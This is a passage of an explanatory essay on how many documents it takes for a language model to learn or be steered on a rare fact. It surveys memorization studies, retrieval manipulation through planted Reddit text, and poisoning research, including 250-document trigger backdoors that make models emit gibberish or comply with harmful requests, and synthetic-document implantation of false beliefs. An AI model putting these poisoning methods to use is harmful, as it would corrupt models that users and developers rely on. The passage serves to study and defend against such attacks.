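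Luo and Chen tried checking whether the retrieved documents agreed with each other, a defence that resembles a corroboration threshold. It worked poorly, as did telling the model to be sceptical, and some defences removed legitimate recommendations. Product advice may be an unusually hard test, because honest reviewers often disagree about the best product, whereas honest pages about a town's founder should agree.

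An attacker may not need a page of her own. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* (2026) describes a Cornell Tech study of research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. About 13 words of planted text got an invented product into 38% to 51% of answers when the agent retrieved the altered source. Spreading the text over several sources raised this to as much as 62%. The researchers ran a closed test and altered pages only after retrieval, so the figures don't account for the difficulty of getting a comment posted, indexed and retrieved.

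A developer can restrict which sites the system uses, but doing so also excludes rare knowledge. Begeek's *Une simple phrase sur Reddit peut faire dérailler une recherche avec l'IA* reports that the Cornell researchers tried blocking community sites, filtering sources and scanning finished answers, and that none of these worked well without making the answers worse. Commercial tools already make different choices, with user-written content making up about 12% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent. The stricter policy must reduce the influence of anonymous commenters, but it would also exclude a historian who publishes on a forum.

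Retrieval speeds up both attacks and corrections. Germain's attack took a day, whereas a page meant for training data has no effect until the developer trains a new model. If somebody shows that the historian's page is wrong, the operator can remove it from the index and change the next answer without retraining.

A retrieval system can also show where an answer came from. A model that learned the founder's name in training usually can't show that the name came from one page, while a retrieval system can link to the page and indicate that it found no other. This helps only if users pay attention, and Germain says people rarely follow the links.

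Because the sources are available when the question arrives, a developer can also set the threshold to suit the question. The system might require three independent sources for the dose of a rare drug, and decline to answer if it finds fewer. For the founder of a small town, it might accept one source and attribute the name to the historian. She could still decide which name the system gives, but a user who read the attribution would know that it came from her.

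## How many examples or mentions a model needs to learn a rare case

The historian's page can influence a model only if the model learns from it. By Feldman's theorem, failing to learn singletons raises a model's error, but a real model may still fail to learn them. Image classifiers learn some answers from a single training example, while language models seem to need more than one mention of a fact before they can reliably answer a question about it. The number of mentions needed depends on the model's size, how the mentions are worded, and when they come in training.

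### Photographs that depend on one training example

Feldman and Zhang ran the first direct test, using models they had trained on random 70% subsets of the data. For any given ImageNet photograph, about 1,400 of the 2,000 models were trained with it and about 600 without it. Feldman and Zhang prove that the typical error of a score estimated from two such groups is at most about √(1/600 + 1/1,400), or 0.05. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they trained 4,000 models, which reduces the limit to about 0.035.

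About 32% of the ImageNet training examples had memorization scores of 0.3 or more. Training without them lowered accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random set of the same size. The difference is modest because only some of the high-scoring examples are unusual photographs that help the model classify similar ones in the test set. Others are ambiguous or mislabelled and don't improve accuracy.

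Feldman and Zhang looked for answers that depend on one photograph, which removing a third of the data can't reveal. They searched for pairs of one training and one test photograph from the same class, in which the training photograph had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test photograph.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test images influenced | Share of test set | Influenced by only one training image |
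|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.3% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.9% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.9% | 1,298 |

The last column is the best evidence for dependence on single examples. In ImageNet, 1,298 of the 1,462 test photographs appear in only one pair. If two training photographs could fully replace each other, removing either one from the full dataset would change nothing, but each would still have an estimated influence of about 0.3, because the other is missing from 30% of the subsets. Both would then pass the threshold, and the test photograph would appear in two pairs.

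Feldman and Zhang also retrained the CIFAR-100 network without the training photographs in these pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Accuracy on the 888 influenced test photographs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.5 percentage points, 2.4 of which came from those 888 photographs. The removed photographs therefore helped almost only with a few similar cases, as Feldman's model of subpopulations predicts.

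Some of these pairs exist only because of how people collected the data. Influences above 0.4 almost always come from near-duplicates or photographs taken together. More than 80% of the influences are below 0.4, and most of those pairs show similar subjects in unrelated photographs. In a typical genuine case, one training example raises the probability of the right answer by 15 to 40 percentage points, far less than the 88 points in the town example. Even if all 1,298 ImageNet photographs had an influence of 0.4, they would account for only about 1 point of overall accuracy. Influences below the 0.15 threshold would add to this total, but 1 point is well short of the 8 that Feldman calculated for singletons under Zipf's law.

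To save computation, Feldman and Zhang also tried training the whole CIFAR-100 network once and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. They found 38 examples with memorization scores above 0.25 this way, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network on each subset. The earlier layers had already learned to place the memorized photographs close to other photographs of the same class. A developer therefore could not remove one contributor's influence by retraining only the last layer without her data.

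Text classifiers show a similar pattern, though the evidence is less direct. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on three tasks. In one task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, removing the 30% of reviews with the highest memorization scores lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. The high-scoring reviews were often atypical. In the highest-scoring tenth of negative reviews, 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% for all negative reviews. In another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a high-scoring example depended on knowing that an iPod is an MP3 player, and the two terms appeared together only once in the training data.

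Zheng and Jiang removed about 2,000 reviews at a time, so their test doesn't show that any answer depended on a single review. The losses were probably small because DistilBERT had already learned a lot of English before training on any reviews.

### A passage seen once

Image classifiers are usually trained on the same dataset dozens of times over, so even a photograph that appears in it only once is repeated dozens of times. Language models may be trained on most documents only once, so the results for photographs don't show whether a language model would learn anything lasting from the historian's page.

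Researchers usually estimate the effect of one document with influence functions, which use a finished model to predict how it would differ if an example had counted slightly less in training. Zheng and Jiang computed their scores this way. But Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, cite evidence that influence functions poorly approximate retraining without the example. They measured the effect directly by training 32 small language models from scratch. Each model used the GPT-2 design, with 124 million parameters, and was trained on one pass through 2.5 billion tokens of web text.

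In 24 of the models, Speck and Shepard replaced one of the 256 text sequences in a single training step with a sequence that contained a 194-token passage. Eight models received a passage about Jimmie Nicol, a real person whom the training data mention four times. Another eight received one about Gizmo Harrington, a person the researchers invented, and eight received random characters. The last eight models had no insertion. Models that started from the same random seed were bit-for-bit identical until the insertion at step 200 of 9,536.

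Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of the two biographies predicted it better than models that had seen the other, for all eight seeds. The gain was 0.039 nats per token for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one. This means the models gave each correct token about 4% more probability on average, for example 10.4% instead of 10%. At the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a gain for either passage.

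The models learned a little from one exposure. The relative gain was 4%, and about a third larger on words that carried the content of the passage. Speck and Shepard didn't ask the models questions about either person, but a gain that small would rarely change an answer.

The evidence that the models then forgot the passage is weaker than it first appears. For the invented person, the experiment could reliably detect a final gain of 0.025 nats or more, so over half of the original gain might have survived unnoticed. The best estimate is that about a quarter did, though that could be due to chance. For the real person, the smallest reliably detectable gain was 0.079 nats, which is larger than the original gain, so the experiment would probably have missed the gain even if the models had forgotten nothing. The evidence of forgetting therefore comes mainly from one passage about one invented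 person. Speck and Shepard also note that they had not registered this measurement in advance, and that they tried only one model size, one corpus and one moment of insertion. They inserted the passage just 2% of the way into training, which left the models plenty of time to forget it.

The insertion had a much larger effect on the models' weights. By the end of training, the distance between a model with an inserted passage and its unmodified twin was 44% of the distance between two models with different random seeds. But this distance was nearly the same for both biographies and for random characters. So a contributor can change a model's weights considerably without the model learning what she wrote, which makes the size of the change a poor measure of her influence.

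### Counting mentions in Wikipedia

Many obscure facts are mentioned more than once, and researchers have studied how recall depends on the number of mentions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) estimated how common a fact was by counting documents, and found that models struggle to learn the rare ones. Chang and colleagues (2024) inserted made-up facts during pretraining and tested whether the model could recall them. Two later studies trained small models on Wikipedia, where it is easier to count the mentions of each fact.

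In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters, using four different architectures. For each fact, they counted the sentences that named both its subject and its answer. They then tested recall with multiple-choice questions. Each option was written as a complete statement, such as "The capital of Uganda is" followed by a city, and the statement the model gave the highest probability counted as its answer. The models were right 26% to 33% of the time on facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, compared with 79% to 89% on facts with more.

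Christoph and colleagues also fitted a curve for the probability of a correct answer after x mentions,

F(x) = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α,

where a higher α means that the model learns more from each mention. The estimates of α range from 0.084 for the weakest model to 0.120 for the best. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Mentions | Weakest model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 17% | 19% |
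| 10 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 40% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 62% |

The best model reaches 50% accuracy at about 110 mentions and the weakest at about 840. These figures are rough. The curve clearly underestimates accuracy on very common facts, since the best model was right about 85% of the time on facts with at least 1,024 mentions. The 12% for facts with no mentions reflects guesses, inferences from other facts and mentions that the count missed. Even so, the curve suggests that one mention adds only 5 to 7 percentage points to what the model could have guessed.

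Counting only names misses many mentions, because a page may name a town once and afterwards call it "the town" or "it". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) used software to link such indirect references throughout Wikipedia to the right person, place or thing, then trained models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on the text. The models' accuracy depended most closely on how many chunks of text mentioned both the subject and the answer, and less on how often either appeared or how many people viewed the subject's page.

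Gottesman and colleagues used a harder test called PopQA, in which the model has to produce the answer itself. Their models correctly answered 66% of questions about facts whose subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% of questions overall, because most concern rare facts. Two other models of similar size, trained on far more text, scored 14% and 15% overall, mostly because they recalled more of the rare facts. Their training text may also have mentioned those facts more often, so the comparison doesn't show that they needed fewer mentions to learn them.

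The two studies seem to conflict on whether larger models learn rare facts better. Gottesman and colleagues found that size helped with facts that appeared in at least 100 chunks but made little difference below that. Christoph and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with larger models doing better on facts with up to 128 mentions but no better on the most common ones. The difference between the tests probably explains part of this. After ten mentions, a larger model may be able to rank the founder's name above a few alternatives, but not to produce it when every other name is possible. Other factors matter too. On facts with fewer than 1,024 mentions, a model with 208 million parameters based on Meta's Llama design did slightly better than a GPT-2 model with 355 million.

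A few mentions are sometimes enough for a model to learn a fact. Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model every 20,000 training steps to see which facts it had learned and forgotten since the previous test. It had learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared in 1 to 10 chunks between tests. It had also forgotten about 5% of the facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times.

Neither study can show what would happen if someone published ten more pages about the town. Facts with thousands of mentions are usually about famous subjects, so the model has also been trained on a lot of related text, and some of these facts are easy to guess. Effects that seem to come from the number of mentions may therefore come from the subject's fame.

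### Inserting texts at random

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by randomly choosing how often each text would appear. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, after deleting documents that matched the texts they planned to insert. They inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts included artificial biographies that gave a person's birthplace, birthday, university, email address and other details.

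Wei and colleagues first tested whether a model's predictions reveal which biographies were in its training data. They measured how often the model predicted an inserted biography better than one they had left out, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. For the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens, the figure was 54% after one copy, hardly enough to identify an inserted biography. It rose to 65% after four copies, 90% after sixteen and 100% after sixty-four.

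The larger model trained on 100 billion tokens could also fill in missing details. After 16 copies, it was right nearly 100% of the time when the prompt contained the rest of the biography. Its accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the person's name, as an ordinary user's question would.

A single copy could still improve accuracy when the question closely matched the training text. Wei and colleagues inserted questions from standard tests, with their answers, into the training text. With one copy, accuracy rose on PopQA and on two tests of common sense. This is weak evidence that the models learned facts they could use elsewhere, because they had already seen the test questions in nearly the same form.

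The number of copies needed also depends on the size of the corpus. On nearly all the tests, models trained on 500 billion tokens had memorized less after a given number of copies than models trained on 100 billion. If nobody else writes about the town, the historian's page therefore has less effect as the corpus grows. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as in the smaller corpus. If only relative frequency mattered, 16 copies in the smaller corpus would correspond to 2,400 in Llama 3's. The true number is probably much lower, because the larger models in the experiment needed fewer copies than the smaller ones. Wei and colleagues also varied the size of the corpus only fivefold, which is too little to support an extrapolation to Llama 3.

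Timing mattered at least as much. In six further models with 1 billion parameters, Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during part of training. The finished model showed no sign of having memorized the texts when all the copies came in the first quarter, but when they came in the last quarter, it had memorized more than a model that received them throughout. This supports the earlier finding with far more text and many more copies. It also means that Speck and Shepard's single early exposure was close to the worst case for the contributor, and a page that came near the end of training could have a more lasting effect.

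Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training so that the model forgets it. A developer could likewise train on data from unknown contributors first and trusted sources last. This would limit steering, though without a formal guarantee. It would also have the usual drawback that the model would forget the founder's name along with any lies, unless a trusted source repeated the name.

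### Repeating a sentence or rewording it

The insertions were mostly exact copies, whereas independent authors describe the same fact in different words. Allen-Zhu and Li had found in experiments with artificial biographies that varied wording helps a model use a fact instead of just reciting it. Wei and colleagues tested this by training a model on paraphrases of their biographies. When a biography appeared many times, their larger model was better at supplying details from the name alone if it had seen paraphrases instead of copies. But a model trained on reworded questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, still failed to answer the originals.

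O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer benefit in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*. They fine-tuned models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they used either one sentence in two fixed formats, repeated many times, or 24 varied examples that included rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. They then asked the models new questions, some of which required applying the fact.

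Models trained on the repeated sentence often stated the fact without answering the question. Asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, such a model might reply that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. The share of answers that mentioned the fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that answered the question correctly, and repeating the sentence more often did not close this gap. For models trained on varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points.

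Varied training also helped the smaller model retain earlier facts. O'Neill and colleagues taught it twenty facts, one after another, and then tested it on the first nineteen. It answered 1% of the questions correctly after training on repeated sentences for every fact, and 46% after training on varied examples. Training on one sentence over and over seems to damage what the model has already learned. In a second experiment, varying the wording of only the first fact made no clear difference to whether the model retained it, but varying the wording of the ten facts that followed raised accuracy on the first by about 38 points.

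Ordinary pretraining text is varied, so the 1% is weak evidence of how quickly a pretrained model would forget the town's founder. Fine-tuning also concentrates on one fact at a time, while in pretraining the historian's page is only one of many texts that affect the same update. The 24 examples are therefore not an estimate of how many web pages a model needs to learn a fact.

O'Neill and colleagues also found that a model may retain part of a fact after it stops answering questions about it correctly. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated sentences failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median case, its log-probability for the sentence stating the fact still kept 69% of the increase from training. Similarly, a model that names the wrong founder may have kept some trace of the historian's page, which further mentions could strengthen.

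### Whether a handful is enough

The experiments differ so much in what they count as learning that no single threshold fits all of them:

| Study | Parameters | Mentions | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speck and Shepard | 124 million | 1, early in training | Predicting the passage | 4% more probability per token after 50 steps, no detectable gain at the end |
| Christoph and colleagues | 172–432 million | Fewer than 1,024 | Choosing among answers | 26–33% right |
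| Christoph and colleagues | 172–432 million | 1,024 or more | Choosing among answers | 79–89% right |
| Gottesman and colleagues | 1 billion | 1–10 between tests | Producing the answer | 8% newly learned |
| Wei and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 copy | Telling seen from unseen biographies | 54% (chance is 50%) |
| Wei and colleagues | 8 billion | 16 copies | Telling seen from unseen biographies | 90% |
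| Wei and colleagues | 8 billion | 16 copies | Supplying a detail, given the rest of the biography | Nearly 100% right |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 4 billion, fine-tuned | One sentence, repeated | New questions after later facts | 1% right |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 4 billion, fine-tuned | 24 varied examples | New questions after later facts | 46% right |

A handful of examples is enough for some photographs and a minority of facts, but too few for most rare facts in language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen copies can be enough if the question contains plenty of context. Answering a plain question probably requires dozens or hundreds of mentions, but fewer if the model is larger, the wording varies or the mentions come late in training.

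The historian therefore has less influence than the theory suggested. A model of this kind that was trained on her page once will probably get the founder wrong whether or not she told the truth. Stopping it from learning from single pages would then do little harm, because it has hardly learned from them. People who can supply dozens of mentions have more influence over its answers about rare cases. Sometimes these are independent authors, but one person can also publish the same claim on dozens of pages. Developers often delete duplicates before training, as happened with Wei and colleagues' base corpus. But anyone can have a language model write paraphrases, which are harder to detect, and the model may learn the claim better from them than from copies.

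It is hard to say whether the same holds for the most capable models. They are generally much larger than the models in these experiments, which should reduce the number of mentions they need, but they also train on much more text, which should increase it. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger because they usually don't know how often a fact appears in the training data or when the model saw it. A developer could find out by inserting invented facts a random number of times at random points in a full training run, then asking the finished model ordinary questions about them.

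Such a test would also have to include whatever the developer does to the data before training. If the developer repeats some documents, the model sees any singleton among them several times. If the developer has another model rewrite documents in different styles, the historian's single page could become dozens of mentions, all naming the founder she chose, and that one page might then be enough for the model to learn the name.

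## How many documents it takes to change a model's answer

One page rarely changes a language model's answer, but someone who can publish many pages may still be able to change it. If false documents must make up a certain share of the training data to have an effect, training on more text makes a model harder to change, but if a fixed number is enough, more text gives no protection. Experiments with hidden triggers support a fixed number, though experiments with facts suggest that the number also depends on how much accurate text covers the same subject.

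### A near-constant number for a triggered behaviour

Earlier work on poisoning pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 such documents were enough to poison the model.

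Researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest of these trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 randomly placed poisoned documents that trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

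The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity (roughly, how unpredictable a text is) when the trigger was present. A rise of 50 already means visibly degraded text, and by the end of training the rises exceeded 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

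A constant number could result from two effects cancelling out. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which might offset the dilution by clean text. To check this, Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. A given number of poisoned documents had a similar effect in each case, so a fourfold change in clean text made little difference by itself. Some cancellation is still possible over the full twentyfold range, and the researchers suggest that model size may contribute.

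Other behaviours followed the same pattern. The researchers resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. With the number of poisoned examples fixed, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the result.

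The figure of 250 documents applies only to a simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would survive the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and in the German experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also tested only three document counts. Since 100 failed and 250 succeeded, the true minimum could differ between models by a factor of up to 2.5. It probably differs by less, because the attack began to work at similar stages of training across model sizes.

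### Why more clean text did not help

A likely explanation is that none of the clean text contradicted the attack, because the trigger phrase probably appeared nowhere else in the training data. An attacker then needs only enough poisoned documents for the model to learn the behaviour at all.

On this explanation, the dispute over whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the data may be partly about different cases. Suppose a model gives whichever answer more documents support, as long as there are enough of them to learn from. If one web page in a million discusses a certain drug, a corpus of 100 million pages contains 100 honest pages about it, and a corpus of a billion contains 1,000. The number of false pages needed to outnumber them grows in proportion to the corpus, as if the attacker needed a fixed share of the data. A trigger phrase has no honest pages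 in either corpus, so the number of false pages needed stays the same. The historian's town has one page in both, unless somebody else writes about it. The Lethal Dose Conjecture also implies that a case's protection comes from honest examples of that case.

Souly and colleagues don't propose this explanation, and their main experiments don't test it. A direct test would add documents in which ordinary text follows the trigger and measure how many are needed to stop the attack.

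Some of their fine-tuning results do fit it. For every poisoned example, the training data contained a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The attack still worked, even though these refusals taught the opposite response to requests that differed only in lacking the trigger. The fine-tuned models also kept refusing requests that contained a phrase similar to the trigger. They had apparently learned the trigger as a separate case, unaffected by honest examples of similar requests.

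Unrelated text may still have some effect. Wei and colleagues inserted biographies and other texts into pretraining data and found that models memorized less from the same number of copies when the corpus was five times larger, even though nothing in it contradicted those texts. The two findings are compatible if dilution has a moderate effect, which an experiment comparing only 100, 250 and 500 documents could easily miss.

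### Implanting a false fact

Teaching a model a false fact has taken more documents than teaching it to respond to a trigger. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a false claim as true. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, usually 40,000 of them mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. To test whether the model had adopted the claim, they asked it open questions, gave it tasks in which the claim mattered, and had another model argue against the claim.

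The model's answers typically began to favor the false claim at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. With 10,000, it usually answered direct questions with the false version if the claim was conceivable, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022, or that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, needed more documents and were easier to undo afterwards. Across 24 false facts, the probability that the original model assigned to the false version explained about 60% of the variation in success on most tests.

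The 2,000 to 10,000 documents are 8 to 40 times as many as 250, but they were shorter, at about 500 tokens on average, so they contain only about 2.4 to 12 times as many tokens. The range is rough because Slocum and colleagues tested only 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents.

The model's prior knowledge probably explains part of the remaining difference. It had learned during pretraining who joined the LIV tour, so the false documents had to change an existing answer. The tests were also harder, because a model that has read about methane in concrete must use the claim in answers to new questions, whereas the trigger documents contained exactly the behaviour that the researchers later looked for.

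These counts don't carry over directly to pretraining, because Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a finished assistant. The false documents came last, made up half the documents in this stage, and weren't mixed with honest documents about the same subject, all of which should make a false fact easier to implant. In pretraining, honest and false pages about a subject are mixed together, and honest ones may follow the false ones. But a model in pretraining may not have a settled answer yet when it reaches the false pages. The fine-tuning also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, and it is unclear how this affects the number of documents needed.

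The number of different documents mattered less than the amount of training on them. When the researchers kept the number of training steps constant but used far fewer documents, each repeated many times, the model learned the more plausible claims about as well, but learned an implausible claim less well. With 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, the share of open questions it answered in line with the implausible claim fell from 80% to 50%. If a developer repeats documents during training, a contributor may therefore need to write fewer of them.

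The apparent credibility of the sources hardly mattered. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the model adopted the claims about equally often. This gives less reason to hope that a model will discount false pages that lack reputable sources. However, the researchers compared whole sets of documents and did not test what happens when credible and anonymous documents in the same set contradict each other. A model might still favour the credible side in that case, and Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did learn to trust sources that looked reliable.

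In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 40 false facts with 1, 10, 100 or 500 documents per fact. They measured its "belief rate" on 80 other facts, which they supplied in the prompt. According to their table, the rate was 0.08 for the original model, 0.21 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. These rates measure how readily the model learned to treat a claim in its prompt as its own knowledge, not how many documents it takes to implant a fact.

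When Sutradhar and Roger implanted single facts for comparison, they used 10,000 documents per fact. The resulting models were worse at telling real people, places and companies from invented ones. Slocum and colleagues found that their models tended to bring up the implanted subject when answering loosely related questions, although mixing in ordinary web pages and marking the false documents with a special prefix reduced this. Such side effects might help a developer notice thousands of false documents concentrated in a fine-tuning set, but they would probably be weaker in pretraining, where the same documents would be a tiny part of the data.

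### Rare and common topics

If accurate training text protects a model's answer, poisoning should do more damage on rare topics, which have less of it, than on common ones. Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, tested this with ten pairs of topics from the same field, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. They measured popularity by Google searches and Wikipedia page views. For each topic, they changed one detail in otherwise accurate text, such as the year a company was founded, turned the text into questions and answers, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them.

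After 200 such examples, the error rate on the altered detail had risen by 34.9 percentage points for common topics and 53.6 for rare ones. (The 54.6% difference reported in the abstract seems to be the relative gap between those two figures.) Rare topics needed about 40% fewer examples for the same rise in error rate. The gap between the two increases probably underestimates the effect of rarity, because a model that already makes many errors on rare topics has less room to get worse.

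Two hundred examples is far fewer than the thousands Slocum and colleagues needed. But Peng and colleagues used examples with almost the same question as the test, and they counted any wrong answer as damage, whether or not it was the planted one. Their result is therefore better evidence about how topics differ than about how many documents steering takes. Even their rare topics are covered by a good deal of honest text. A model would start with an even weaker answer, or none, about a town with only a single page.

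Peng and colleagues also mixed in 49 or 99 times as much general Wikipedia text, and rare topics remained more vulnerable. This text was not about the poisoned topics, so the experiment doesn't show how training on honest pages alongside false ones about the same topic would affect the model. Common topics were presumably less vulnerable because of pretraining.

False claims about rare topics also have less effect on related topics. When errors about a common topic such as Nvidia rose by about 42 points, errors about related common topics such as AMD rose by about 15. For rare topics, errors on the target could rise by about 65 points while errors on related topics rose by less than 7.5. An attack on a rare topic would thus leave fewer signs elsewhere. Even attacks on common topics barely changed scores on general tests. After 250 false examples, the model's MMLU score had fallen only from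 68.3 to 67.1.

An earlier study found almost the opposite relationship between rarity and damage. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, reversed the labels of training examples from particular subgroups and measured how much accuracy fell on new examples from the same subgroup. One dataset consisted of internet comments labelled as toxic or not, with subgroups defined by subject, such as non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists. The table gives the average fall in accuracy for each size of subgroup, as a range over four small language models:

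| Share of the subgroup's labels reversed | Fewer than 200 comments | 200 to 5,000 comments | More than 5,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0–4 points | 12–20 points | 13–28 points |
| Half | 0–7 points | 21–42 points | 60–71 points |
| Two thirds | 1–13 points | 27–61 points | 82–84 points |

Gupta and colleagues start from a theoretical learner that treats each subgroup separately and follows the majority of that subgroup's labels. An attacker who reverses more than half of the labels in a subgroup therefore controls the learner's answer for all of it. The largest subgroups behaved roughly this way, with limited damage when a third of their labels were false and nearly complete damage when two thirds were. The smallest subgroups hardly changed even when two thirds of their labels were false.

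The smallest subgroups were probably safe because the models could learn to classify comments about them from the rest of the data. Insults against a small religious group use many of the same words as insults against a large one, so thousands of correct labels on other comments contradicted the reversed ones. In Feldman's sense, such a subgroup isn't a subpopulation of its own. But correct text about other towns doesn't contradict a false name for one town's founder, however much of it there is. The two studies can therefore both be right, because a rare case is vulnerable when its answer is arbitrary but not when the model can infer the answer from common cases.

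This protection may weaken as models get better at telling cases apart. Reversing two thirds of the labels in a subgroup of 314 comments lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 2 points and a larger model's by 82. The larger model could apparently distinguish the subgroup from other comments well enough to learn its false labels.

Evidence on model size is otherwise mixed. Peng and colleagues found that models with about 70 billion parameters resisted false details better than those with 7 or 8 billion, especially on rare topics. Slocum and colleagues found that larger models adopted false claims at least as fully as smaller ones. Larger models generally know more, which makes it harder to teach them a false claim, but they also learn more from each document. Which effect is stronger may depend on the type of training and the claim.

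### When sources disagree

None of these experiments added controlled numbers of honest and false documents about the same arbitrary fact to the pretraining data. The closest evidence comes from disagreements that already exist on the web. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 questions on which sources give different answers. For example, sources give both 26 and 27 August 1910 as Mother Teresa's date of birth. They drew the disagreements from web documents that a standard quality filter would discard, then kept only those in which independent, authoritative sources supported each answer.

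Thirty-two models answered the questions without being able to look anything up. Kimi K3, the best of them, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for 45.3%. For the other 2.4%, it gave neither or added a wrong answer. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave both accounts about 5% of the time on average.

Pan and colleagues then counted the documents that supported each account. Models tended to give the account with more documents, but they were more likely to give both when more documents supported the less common one. For example, if ten pages name one founder and three name another, a capable model may be able to give both names. A contributor who adds false pages might therefore change the model's usual answer without removing the correct one, which a user could still get by asking whether sources disagree.

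This is weak evidence about deliberate poisoning. The disagreements arose naturally, and the more common account may also come from better sources or be more plausible. A model may have learned both accounts but give only one. The low failure rate also doesn't show that large models learn facts from single pages, since sources outside the original documents supported every account.

### A contributor who can write many documents

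These results suggest a rough rule. To change an answer, a contributor needs enough documents for the model to learn it, and more than the honest documents that support a different answer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model needs 250 documents to learn a fact:

| Honest documents on the case | False documents needed | What sets the number |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 250 | Learning the answer |
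| 10 | About 250 | Learning the answer |
| 1,000 | More than 1,000 | Outnumbering honest sources |
| 100,000 | More than 100,000 | Outnumbering honest sources |

Under this rule, a few honest pages provide little protection. If the historian and nine neighbours all name the right founder, their ten pages may be too few for the model to learn from, while one person with 250 pages can still teach it a false name. Honest pages would start to help only when there were enough of them to compete with the false ones. The rule doesn't account for timing, wording or plausibility, and the real boundary is surely less sharp. In the experiment with comments, the largest subgroups lost 13 to 28 points when only a third of their labels were false.

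Slocum and colleagues estimate that generating 40,000 documents cost about $80 with one commercial model and less with another. Getting them into a training set is probably harder. Developers filter web pages for quality and remove duplicates, whereas the researchers in these experiments put their documents directly into the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset. That is over a thousand times the share that 250 documents made up of their largest model's training data. But it is an upper estimate for text on every subject, and many false pages about one small town would be more conspicuous.

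A cap on each document's influence weakens as one person writes more documents, and at ε = 0.1 it gives no useful guarantee against 250 of them. To stop all 250 together from changing an answer's probability by more than a factor of e, the developer would need ε = 0.004 per document, and ten accurate pages could then raise the probability of the right answer by only about 4%. A cap per contributor would avoid this, but only if the developer could tell that one person wrote all 250.

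## What models with capped influence lose on rare cases

Developers can already train a language model with a formal cap on the influence of each piece of text. Researchers have found that these models recall far fewer facts than ordinary ones. They are also worse at most other tasks, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss is specific to rare cases.

### Clipping and noise

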